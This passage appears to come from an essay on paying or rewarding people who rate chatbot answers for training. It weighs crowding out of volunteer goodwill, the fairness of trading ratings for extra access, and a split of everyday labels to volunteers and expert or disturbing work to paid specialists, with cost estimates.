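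Crowding out is probably weakest where people already rate for selfish reasons. Someone who votes to find out which model wrote an answer loses nothing when a lawyer is paid to rate. Crowding out is likely to be strongest in communities like Aya's, where people contributed for the sake of their language. If a developer hired two speakers of that language and asked the other twenty to continue for free, there would be a real risk that the twenty would stop.

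Access could also crowd out goodwill. A slightly higher message limit works like a token payment, and a volunteer who had been rating to be helpful might start to wonder whether rating was worth the time.

### Is access a fair reward?

One objection to tiered access is that it gets people to work unpaid for a profitable company. If a developer will pay a lawyer $400 an hour, it seems unfair to offer a volunteer only more messages.

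How bad the bargain is for raters depends on how long each label takes. Suppose 100 labels earn a month of access that a rater values at $20. That is equivalent to $12.63 an hour if each label takes 57 seconds, but $1.72 an hour if each takes 419 seconds. Buying the same labels at $1 each, the lowest price Lambert gives, would cost the developer $100.

The usual reply is that users receive a service they value and can leave whenever they like. This has some force, because someone with free time and little money may find it easier to spend an hour and a half rating than to pay $20. If the developer had to pay wages instead, it would probably hire other people, and the volunteers would lose their access without gaining a job.

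But people who are free to leave may still gain nothing by staying, like the moderate users in the two-tier scheme. The developer also partly controls how attractive leaving is. In the earlier example of a small free tier, withdrawing that tier would double the amount of rating that moderate users agree to do, even though they would all still have joined freely.

Raters also need to know that they are making a trade, and some of Arena's voters apparently don't. A developer could tell raters what it uses their labels for, whether it sells the labels and roughly how long the work takes. It could also publish the labels, as OpenAssistant did, so that the public benefits too.

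Offering access in return for ratings seems fair when people quickly rate answers to their own questions and know about the trade. It is much harder to defend for hours of expert work, or for reading descriptions of violence, when the same companies pay other people to do the same work.

### Which work should volunteers do?

Volunteers are best suited to questions of everyday taste. Any user can judge in a minute which of two replies is clearer, friendlier or closer to what the person wanted, and a large, varied group of users can judge this better than a few professionals. Hired specialists are better suited to proofs, diagnoses, legal arguments and rubrics. Disturbing material also belongs with paid staff, because an employer can limit how much of it each person reads and pay for counselling. Wages don't prevent the harm it does.

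Such a division wouldn't save the developer much money, because the specialists account for most of the cost. Suppose a developer needs 95,000 everyday labels at 57 seconds each and 5,000 difficult ones at 419 seconds each. At $15 an hour, the rate Xu and Malkin paid on Prolific, the everyday labels would cost about $22,600. At $300 an hour, the difficult ones would cost about $174,600. Getting all the everyday labels from volunteers would cut the bill by only 11%, before counting the cost of their access. The stronger reason to use volunteers is that they are the model's intended users and ask questions that a developer wouldn't think to pay someone to ask.

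The developer then has to decide which pairs to send to specialists. It is safer to send whole topics, such as mathematics and medicine, from the start than to send only the pairs on which the reward model has low confidence. Selecting by low confidence would miss pairs like the two proofs, where a reward model trained on ordinary raters' labels is wrong with high confidence.

Specialists could also check a random sample of the pairs that volunteers have settled. If volunteers are consistently wrong about 2% of them, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one such pair. At the rates above, checking the sample would cost about $5,200.

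Keeping the two kinds of work separate might also reduce crowding out, since volunteers would not see anyone else paid for the same task. The difficult case is a volunteer who turns out to be an expert. If a mathematician has spent months carefully labelling proofs, the developer should probably offer her a contract. Her record is better evidence of skill than most job interviews, and it would partly solve the earlier problem of verifying who is a specialist. Hiring her this way would also give other volunteers a new reason to copy a chatbot's answers, because a good record could lead to a paid job.
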